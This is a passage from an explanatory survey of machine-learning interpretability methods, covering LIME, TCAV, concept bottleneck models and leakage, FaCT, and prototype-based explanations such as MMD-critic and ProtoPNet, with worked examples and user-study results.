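Security analysts, by contrast, preferred raw data. Their model detected malware that generates a long list of internet domain names and tries to contact each one until the attacker answers. It used features such as the number of failed look-ups and the randomness of the names, but the analysts found the underlying logs more useful because their next step was to investigate the specific domains. Six clinicians who tested a model of complications after heart surgery likewise found a patient's original pulse signal more useful than its average. Satellite operators needed to know which readings were real and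 which ones software had filled in for missing data.

These lessons come from project work, and Zytek and colleagues give no figures on how well people performed with each kind of feature. The lessons still suggest a pattern, in which the analysts and clinicians already knew how to read the raw data and needed it for their next decision, whereas teachers wanted a summary of behaviour spread over many records. Where both needs arise, a designer can show the derived feature and link it to the raw data, as the clinicians' tool did. Readers also need time to learn each invented feature, which is a reason to prefer features their profession already uses.

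### LIME: explaining a prediction in patches or words

In tabular data, a designer can often get back to a readable feature by reversing a transform. A pixel has no readable version to go back to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, dealt with this by testing how the model reacts to changes in larger units that people can recognise. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explains one prediction as follows:

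1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels. For a text, use the words.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out or words deleted. Describe each copy by a row of ones and zeros, *z*′, that records which units remain.
3. Run the model *f* on every copy *z* and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight π that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original *x*.
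5. Fit a linear model *g* to the outputs, with only a few non-zero coefficients, and report those coefficients.

The fitting step minimises the weighted squared error:

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *D* measures distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

Suppose a photo has two patches, an animal and some snow, and a classifier gives the photo a 0.9 probability of showing a wolf. The probability falls to 0.8 without the animal, to 0.2 without the snow and to 0.1 without either. The linear model that fits these four outputs has a coefficient of 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the animal, so the classifier is mostly detecting snow.

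The four outputs fit a straight line exactly, which real models' outputs rarely do. In the loan model, debt and not owning a home together add 20 points, but either one alone adds nothing. LIME can explain the score of an applicant with both, removing a feature by setting it to 0. The coefficient for debt is then 10 if all copies have equal weight, and it approaches 20 as σ shrinks and the copy that lacks both features stops affecting the fit. Neither number is wrong, but a reader who sees only one won't know that it depends on σ. The random choice of copies can also change the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty in LIME.

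Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people using a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. All its training photos of wolves had snow in the background, and none of its photos of huskies did. The researchers showed 27 people ten predictions, two of them wrong, and then added the explanations. Before seeing the explanations, 10 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

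In a second test, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of websites about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers with no background in machine learning to mark words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites. The derived units were useful here because people could recognise an irrelevant word without being able to read the model's numbers.

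The choice of units also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". No set of patches can explain that prediction, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### TCAV: testing a trained model for a concept

A highlighted patch tells the reader where a model is looking but not what it has picked up there. A patch on a zebra's flank might matter because of its stripes, its colour or its outline. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive a trained network is to a concept that the user defines with examples. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst does the following:

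1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that one of its internal layers produces.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector, *v*.
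4. For each zebra picture *x*, calculate how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction *v*.
5. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

Step 4 is a directional derivative. If *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations and *h* for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for "zebra", then

$$S(x) = \nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}$$

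If a layer has two neurons, *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1), then *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the picture counts as positive. A value of 0.0004 would count just as much. A concept that barely affects any picture can therefore score 1, because the score measures how consistently a concept raises the output, not how strongly.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a spurious result in which dots appeared to matter for zebras. Some unwelcome results passed this check. For example, in a widely used image classifier, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

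To compare TCAV with saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into the image. They then removed the captions and checked whether accuracy fell, which showed whether a network relied on the caption or the rest of the picture. TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty crowd workers who looked at saliency maps identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment is good evidence against the saliency maps but weaker evidence that TCAV helps people, because none of the workers were given TCAV scores to interpret.

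A doctor looked at TCAV results for a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease was influencing its mild grade. The doctor said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV has no way to do this.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the concepts into the model so that people could correct them. The first part of the model, *g*, takes a raw input *x*, such as a knee x-ray, and predicts named concepts, such as "bone spur" and "narrow joint space". The second part, *f*, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's value and the model will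 update its answer.

Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn together, and λ sets the weight of concept accuracy relative to answer accuracy.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts and on 11,788 photos of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds it did slightly worse, getting the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% with independent training.

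Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels already in the data set, so the experiment measured what a doctor who agreed with those labels could achieve. Koh and colleagues say that only studies with people could establish the benefit in practice.

They also tested whether a linear classifier could recover the concepts from an ordinary network after training, as TCAV has to. The classifier got 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. A network trained without the concepts may not have learned them well. Building them in requires someone to label the training data with every concept, although on the x-rays a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

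### Who chooses the concepts?

TCAV and concept bottleneck models can only report on concepts that someone thought to include. If an analyst tests stripes and dots but not grassland, TCAV will not reveal that a zebra classifier depends on grass. This matters less for some tasks because the profession has already agreed on a list. For example, radiologists grade knee arthritis by the same signs that Koh and colleagues used as concepts. For tasks without an agreed list, Koh and colleagues suggest asking people which attributes distinguish pairs of examples. They also consider adding a side channel that lets the model use the raw input, which helps when the list is incomplete. But then correcting a concept may not fully correct the prediction, because the same information may still reach the output through the side channel.

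Another response is to discover concepts automatically. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-4o to propose attributes for each class, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill, and a second model to find those attributes in the images. It keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and the attributes together cover enough of the object. It then calculates a concept vector as the average activation for image segments that contain the attribute minus the average for other segments. The final explanation is a saliency map divided by concept, which shows the reader where each named concept is in the image.

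Fifty-eight people tested the result on five classes of image. They saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two earlier discovery methods. Guessing would give 20%. The test measures whether people recognise a concept, which they must do before they can use it, but not whether they can then predict or correct the model. On a standard test of faithfulness, which reveals the supposedly important pixels first and tracks the model's confidence, ConEx scored only about one point out of 100 above the best saliency method.

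Automation shifts the choice of concepts from people to a language model and filtering rules. Elisha and colleagues warn that the language model's social biases could pass into the explanations. The filtering rules also favour attributes that lie on the object, so ConEx could miss that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, which is the kind of fault explanations are supposed to expose.

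### Leakage

A concept bottleneck is meant to make the answer depend only on the named concepts. Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose every x-ray with a bone spur should get a "yes" for that concept, but the network gives 0.9 when the arthritis is severe and 0.6 when it is mild. A reader would take both scores as "yes", and the second part of the model could still use the difference to tell severe cases from mild ones.

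*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here *y* is the answer, *c* the yes-or-no concepts, *ĉ* the scores, and *H* the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If half the x-rays with bone spurs show severe arthritis, knowing only that there is a spur leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the arthritis is severe. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 remove that uncertainty, so one bit has leaked.

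Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the knee x-ray task by training models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from a single concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 achieved with all ten concepts. One clinical sign can't contain that much information about the grade, so its score in these models must also have carried other information about the grade.

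Margeloiu and colleagues saw much less of this when the two parts were trained separately, and they suggested that this might be the only version that works as intended. But separate training does not always prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that the scores can carry extra information even when the first part never sees the answers and the concepts are irrelevant to the task. Each score reflects how far a case is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so several scores together can reveal where the case lies in the data.

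Rounding each score to "yes" or "no" is a direct remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Models with unrounded scores still achieved high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. Rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, where it should have been. But rounding also discards legitimate information about how certain the model is that a concept is present.

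Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". To detect such cases, the paper compares how well the predicted concepts and the true concepts predict the answer, starting with the concepts that should be least relevant. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes one score for information leaked about the answer and another for information leaked about other concepts, and applies them to pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage.

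A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and a design called ProbCBM scored 0.108. A design called ECBM had the lowest score, 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore explain little about how it reaches the answer.

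Some leakage may also be worth accepting. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that a model confined to the listed concepts can lose a great deal of accuracy when those concepts don't cover everything relevant. The developer then has to choose between a less accurate model and an incomplete explanation. A developer who accepts the leakage should tell users that the named concepts are only part of the reason for the prediction.

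### Does a concept match its name?

A concept can predict its label accurately and still not represent what its name suggests. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of a bird photo influenced the prediction of each concept. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour did not highlight the leg.

A likely reason is that Koh and colleagues, to remove labelling errors, gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows did. A network trained on such labels can predict the leg colour from anything that identifies the species. Saliency maps are also unreliable, as the caption experiment showed, and Margeloiu and colleagues accept that the maps may be ill-suited to concepts. Koh and colleagues' own x-ray experiments provide stronger evidence. When they set λ so low that joint training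 put little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the second part of the model had learned to rely on something other than what the concepts' names described.

TCAV has a similar difficulty, because its vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Moving the activations along such a vector may also not correspond to any real change in a picture. Bjøru and colleagues instead propose generating an image with the concept changed and running the model on it. They then report the probability that adding the concept would have produced the output in cases where the concept and the output were both absent. The explanation depends on having an accurate causal model of how the concepts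 affect one another.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the problem of matching a network to a prepared list by letting the network supply its own concepts. They insert a sparse autoencoder, a component that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns out of thousands, and which researchers also use to look for derived features inside language models. The rest of the network receives only this rewritten version. Its layers are of a special type that lets each output be split exactly into contributions from the patterns:

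$$\text{score for a class} = \sum_k \text{contribution of concept } k$$

A "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the score for one picture of a school bus. When the model misclassified a picture of basketball as volleyball, the breakdown showed that concepts resembling balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both classes.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked the contributions by deleting concepts in the order of importance FaCT assigned them. Accuracy fell faster than when other importance measures set the order, which suggests that FaCT's figures better identify what the network depends on. The design lowered accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. However, the exact sum applies to this modified network, so FaCT can't explain a model that a company has already deployed.

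In one study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as far easier to interpret than the network's individual channels. Showing which pixels had activated a concept raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point on a five-point scale. These ratings don't show whether the volunteers interpreted the concepts correctly. Someone also has to name the concepts. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic naming tool, its best label for the concept they read as limbs was "flexible". FaCT therefore makes each concept's contribution faithful, but people may still not understand the concept itself.

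### Do readers notice when a concept is imprecise?

When a concept differs from the case it is meant to explain, the model may have made an error or may have generalised sensibly. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can tell the difference. Thirty-three participants judged a simulated AI system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not dangerous. For each of 60 scenes, the system displayed five image snippets to represent the concept it had detected. Müller selected the snippets by hand and varied how they differed from the scene. For a scene of a person walking on the tracks, for example, a generalising concept showed people doing various things on the tracks. Participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

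| Snippets shown for a person walking on the tracks | Type of concept | Average rating, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks | Precise | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on the tracks | Generalisation | 54.8 |
| People standing on the tracks | Wrong action | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | Wrong relation to the tracks | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes | Irrelevant | 31.9 |

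Müller had expected participants to rate generalisations as highly as precise concepts and higher than concepts with the wrong action, but they did neither. They did penalise concepts with the wrong relation to the tracks, the feature that determines danger. The labels participants wrote help explain these ratings. They mentioned the relation to the tracks in 94% of labels for both precise and generalising concepts, but mentioned the action in only 56% of labels for precise concepts and 37% for generalising ones, so many participants may never have noticed that the actions varied.

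The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and railway safety experts might have read the snippets differently. The ratings also mixed opinions of the concept with opinions of the decision. When participants disagreed with the decision, their ratings no longer differed significantly between precise concepts, generalisations and wrong actions. Still, the result suggests a risk for designers who choose concepts by asking users to rate them, because users may prefer the concept that looks most like the current case even when a broader one better describes what the model has learned.

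## When should an explanation consist of examples or prototypes?

When an explanation consists of examples, the reader has to work out what they have in common, as Müller's participants had to with the railway pictures. Unlike a feature attribution, an example shows all the features of a case together, so the reader has to infer which of them affected the output.

Suppose the bank explains a refusal by describing a typical refused customer, a 45-year-old shop worker who has high debt and two late payments and doesn't own a home. The applicant can picture one person instead of weighing separate numbers. But the description doesn't show that the loan model ignores age and occupation, or how debt and home ownership interact.

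Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A viewer may think that a model treats them as similar because of their colour when it relies on their shape. Zhang and colleagues rank examples lowest of four types of explanation in explanatory power, below feature attributions, accounts of a network's hidden units, and rules. They rank explanations by how explicit they are, but a less explicit explanation can still be more useful to someone who knows what to look for. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, note that radiologists diagnose cancer by comparing suspected tumours with typical ones. Examples are most promising for readers like these, who can see what the cases have in common and know which similarities matter.

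### Four kinds of example

The term "example-based explanation" covers at least four things, which answer different questions.

| Kind of example | What it is | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of a class | A typical member of the class | Global |
| Nearest neighbour | The training case most similar to the case at hand | Local |
| Influential case | A training case whose removal would change the model or its output a lot | Local for one output, global for the whole model |
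| Learned prototypical part | A piece of a training case that the model compares with new cases | Global as a set, local when matched to one case |

To find a nearest neighbour, software needs a measure of distance. The simplest is the straight-line distance between raw features. The refused applicant has three late payments, high debt and no home. One past applicant differs only in having two late payments, and another differs only in owning a home, so both are one unit away. But the loan model scores the applicant with two late payments at 40 and refuses the loan, while it scores the homeowner at 25 and approves it. The distance between raw features describes the data and contains little information about the model.

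Researchers have therefore measured distance between a network's internal activations instead, or given more weight to the features that most affect the model's predictions. Poché and colleagues find no agreement on which measure is best. They also doubt that these measures reflect a model's inner workings any better than feature attributions do.

How a neighbour can be used in an explanation also depends on the model's output for it. The homeowner would be a confusing example of why the bank refused the loan, but works well as a counterfactual. The applicant with two late payments can serve as a semi-factual, a case that differs but has the same outcome: the bank would have refused the loan even with one late payment fewer. Both are real people's records, so nobody can dismiss either example as implausible. But most data sets don't contain such a close match for every case.

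Nearest neighbours also don't show which training cases shaped the model. Suppose a model predicts the price of any home as the average of three earlier sales, at £100,000, £200,000 and £900,000. It predicts £400,000, but without the most expensive sale it would predict £150,000. That sale therefore has the most influence, even on the predicted price of a small flat that looks nothing like it.

Retraining a large network once for every training case would take too long. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model. For a training case $z_j$ and a new case $z$, the influence is

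$$IF(z_j, z) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_j)$$

Here ℓ is the model's error on a case, the gradients ∇ measure how that error changes with the model's parameters θ, and *H* describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained parameters. Dividing $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_j)$ by the number of training cases estimates how the parameters would shift if case *j* were removed. For the £900,000 house, the estimate is a fall of £167,000, but the true fall is £250,000. The method assumes that removing a case is a tiny change, which is a poor assumption with only three cases. With a thousand sales, the estimate would be within about 0.1% of the true change.

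Deep networks break other assumptions, including that the training error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Poché and colleagues report disagreement about how much this matters. One group found the estimates fragile, while another argued that they measure something slightly different but still useful. Influential cases can also be hard to interpret, because outliers often have the most influence. This makes them more useful to a developer looking for faulty training data than to an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down.

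### MMD-critic: typical cases and exceptions

A set of typical cases leaves out the unusual ones, and a reader may conclude that the unusual ones don't exist. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore select both prototypes and criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses *m* prototypes *z* from *n* cases *x* to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets differ:

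$$MMD^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j)$$

The kernel *k* measures how similar two cases are. The first term penalises prototypes that resemble one another, and the second rewards prototypes that resemble the data. The third doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the search, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the case that lowers the discrepancy most.

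Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 and 20, and the kernel is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between two numbers. Identical numbers have a similarity of 1, numbers one apart 0.37, numbers two apart 0.02, and numbers further apart almost zero. The best first prototype is 2 or 9, because each is in the middle of a cluster. Say the method takes 2. Adding 9 gives a discrepancy of 0.500 − 0.496 + 0.204 = 0.208. Adding 20 gives 0.31, because 20 resembles no other number. Adding 3 gives 0.44, because 3 mostly represents the same numbers as 2. The prototypes are therefore 2 and 9.

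To find the criticism, the method compares how similar each remaining case is to the data with how similar it is to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x, z_j)$$

For the number 1, the difference is 0.198 − 0.184 = 0.014, so the prototypes represent it well. For 20, it is 0.143 − 0 = 0.143, the largest difference among the remaining cases, so 20 is the criticism. When the user asks for several criticisms, an extra term favours criticisms that differ from each other.

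If the user asks for three prototypes instead of two, 20 becomes the third. Whether the method presents a case as typical or as an exception can depend on how many prototypes the user requests. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, gives the conditions under which the step-by-step search is guaranteed to come close to the best possible set. Different cases must have almost no similarity to one another. With seven cases, the limit is 1/424, far below the 0.37 in the example. The search still found the best of the 21 possible pairs, but the guarantee does not cover this example.

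Kim and colleagues compared photos using 2,048 numbers that a trained network had computed from each one. The prototypes were therefore typical by that network's measure, which may not match a person's judgement. The prototypes also summarise the data and don't explain any model's decisions. A developer can still test a model by running it on the prototypes and criticisms and looking for errors.

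In a pilot study, four people assigned pictures of animals to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with the same number of randomly chosen pictures. When they saw all the pictures, a hundred per group, they were right 56% of the time and took longest. Four participants are too few to show whether criticisms helped, and Jitkrittum lists the small number among the paper's open questions. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later concluded that adding criticisms always helps people grasp a class, but its own score for MMD-critic was worse with criticisms (50.6) than with prototypes alone (53.2).

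### ProtoPNet: a classifier built on prototypical parts

MMD-critic picks prototypes without changing any model. Chen and colleagues built them into the classifier, so that its predictions depend on comparisons with parts of training images. Their network, ProtoPNet, became well known after its publication at a conference in 2019. It identifies the species of a bird in a photo as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photo into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch by a few hundred numbers.
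2. The prototype layer measures the distance from every patch to each of 2,000 learned prototypes, ten for each of 200 species, and converts it into a similarity score.
3. For each prototype, the layer keeps only the highest score from any patch.
4. The last layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up into a total for each species.
5. A standard formula turns the totals into probabilities.

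In symbols, the total for species *k* is

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, \max_{\text{patches } z} \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $p_j$ is a prototype, $w_{kj}$ its weight for the species and ε a small constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6.

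When the network classified a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a prototype head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototype wing with a score of 4.392. If both matches had a weight of 1, they would add 10.891 to the species' total score. The ten woodpecker prototypes are a global explanation of how the network recognizes the species, and the matches in this photo are a local explanation of this classification.

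During training, the network first learns patches and prototypes together, with penalties that pull each photo towards a prototype of its own species and push it away from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species, because the prototype would otherwise be a list of numbers that nobody could display. Finally, it adjusts the weights of its last layer, with a penalty that discourages reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

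ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was built from, and slightly more accurate than two of them. Adding up the scores of several ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on cropped photos, close to the best networks of the time, but gave the reader several times as many prototypes to look at.

### Similar to a network, similar to a person

ProtoPNet's arithmetic is easy to follow, but its similarity scores come from a deep network. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the explanation makes sense only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds.

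In one experiment, researchers changed the brightness of pixels by at most about 3% of the full range, too little for people to see. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the real head. The network still named the right species, so a user who checked only the prediction would not have noticed a problem.

In the other, they compressed the training photos of half the species as JPEGs, which leaves faint traces. They gave the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photo. The two looked alike to people, but the similarity scores fell sharply for the uncompressed version. The network had partly learned to recognise the compression, and a reader could not tell this from an explanation that showed a matching wing.

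The head-on-stomach result required specially designed noise, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The compression result is more worrying because data sets often combine images from different sources. If most scans of a disease came from one hospital's machine, a prototype could match traces of the machine while appearing to match the disease. Hoffmann and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to spot in medical images than in photos of birds. They found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

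In *HIVE*, a study with nearly 1,000 participants, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings differed from the similarity scores of both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In one example, ProtoTree gave scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to patches that people might see as quite different.

Some of this gap may come from how the study displayed the patches. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that the rectangles often cover more than the area that produced the score. In one example, the prototype responded to the background, but its rectangle included part of the subject. They also consider fine-grained ratings unreliable, since people disagree about what each point on a scale means. In their own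 test, they outline the exact area and ask people which of two prototypes is better. These objections weaken HIVE's measurement of the gap, but they don't affect the compression experiment, which used no human ratings.

### Repairs to prototype models

Many later models try to show what a match is based on. One approach is to show several patches for each prototype, so that the reader can see what they share. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to think about which examples to choose. They treat explanation as teaching, in which a teacher picks the examples *x* that would lead a learner to the right conclusion Θ:

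$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

$P_L$ is the learner's belief after seeing the examples, and *P*(*x*) is the teacher's prior probability of choosing them. Suppose a model responds to round things. A red ball and a red plate fit both "red" and "round", so a learner who considers only those two ideas gives "round" a probability of 0.5. A red ball and a green ball rule out "red" and raise the probability of "round" to 1. If the teacher has only these two pairs and no prior preference, then under the formula the teacher chooses the second pair with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A teacher who always takes the best option would choose it every time. The method depends on a correct guess about the learner, because an expert and a novice may draw different conclusions from the same pictures.

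*This Looks Like Those* (2023) tested explanations that show several patches, using its model ProtoConcepts. Users who saw these explanations were right 62.1% of the time in the study's task. Users who saw ProtoPNet's single patches were right 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The result supports showing more than one patch, though users who saw several still made many mistakes.

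Other fixes identify the shared property directly. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) changes one property of an image at a time, such as its hue or shape, and records how much the similarity score falls. If the score falls a lot when the hue changes, colour mattered. LucidPPN, a later model, separates colour from shape and texture during training. *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples* (Kanehira and Harada, 2018) adds a verbal reason, such as "because the colour is red", and chooses examples that point to the right class when the reader combines them with that reason. The reason comes from a separate network trained after the classifier, so it may not match how the classifier reached its answer.

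A prototype explanation may highlight a bird's beak when the similarity score depends on a wider area, including the background. Some models add a training penalty to reduce this mismatch, while ProtoPFaith uses Shapley values to trace each similarity score back to pixels.

None of these repairs has settled the objection. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototypical parts, describes the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved. It adds that training the same model twice can produce different prototypes. A user who has learned to read one version's explanations may have to learn to read new ones after an update.

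Users can also correct the prototypes themselves. In a system called ProtoPDebug, they flag a prototype that depends on something irrelevant, and further training discourages the model from learning it again. This could matter in medicine. Elhadri and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that had learned a prototype of coloured patches, which appeared only in photos of benign lesions. A person can see that fault immediately. But feedback can reduce accuracy if users reject a useful pattern because it looks strange.

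### Do examples improve people's decisions?

A 2021 study of an older image classifier is still useful as history. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen studied 320 laypeople and 11 experts who worked with the classifier. Some saw heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to the classifier, and others saw the nearest training images. Overall, the heatmaps were no more effective than the training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

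In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples as explanations for a system's advice on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither rules nor examples led to better decisions than no explanation, and both made people more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

The two results are compatible. Someone who sees a photo next to its nearest neighbours can check whether they show the same kind of animal, but someone who reads about another diabetic's situation can't tell which details should affect the advice. The studies also compared examples with different alternatives. Examples did well against heatmaps and less well against rules, so neither study shows that examples are better or worse in general.

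HIVE found the same tendency to believe explanations. Its participants were convinced by 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions. In a harder task, they saw four predictions for one photo, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers removed the class names and mostly used bird species that laypeople can't tell apart, so participants had to rely on the explanations. Bird experts might have done better. These figures cover heatmaps as well as prototypes, so they don't show that prototypes are especially misleading.

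Participants still wanted explanations and would give them up only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. Poché and colleagues report that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations. But people often believed explanations of wrong answers, so neither finding shows that examples improve decisions. A better test would include cases where the model is wrong and count how often users notice.

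### Where examples fail

Examples are hard to use when the reader can't take in a case at a glance. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) notes that similar patients can help clinicians if the system can present them understandably. This is easier with an x-ray than with a table. A social worker comparing two rows from the child-welfare model would have to check more than 400 features. The Bayesian Case Model, which Poché and colleagues describe, reduces this work by marking the features that characterise each prototype's group. For the loan model, it might show a typical refused customer with debt, home ownership and late payments highlighted, but not age.

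Some prototypes can't be displayed. Elhadri and colleagues describe a model whose prototypes combine several types of data over time and can't be converted back into a form people can inspect. Medical images can also be too large for many prototype models, which use networks designed for pictures 224 pixels wide. A scan of a tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, and shrinking it may remove the detail that a pathologist needs.

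Privacy rules out other examples. A bank can't show a refused applicant another customer's debts and missed payments, because even without a name, these details may identify the person. The bank could invent a customer instead. Poché and colleagues report that methods could generate plausible cases for small tables of data, but that even recent ones don't do so reliably for images. A hospital that can't share its patients' scans therefore has fewer alternatives than the bank.

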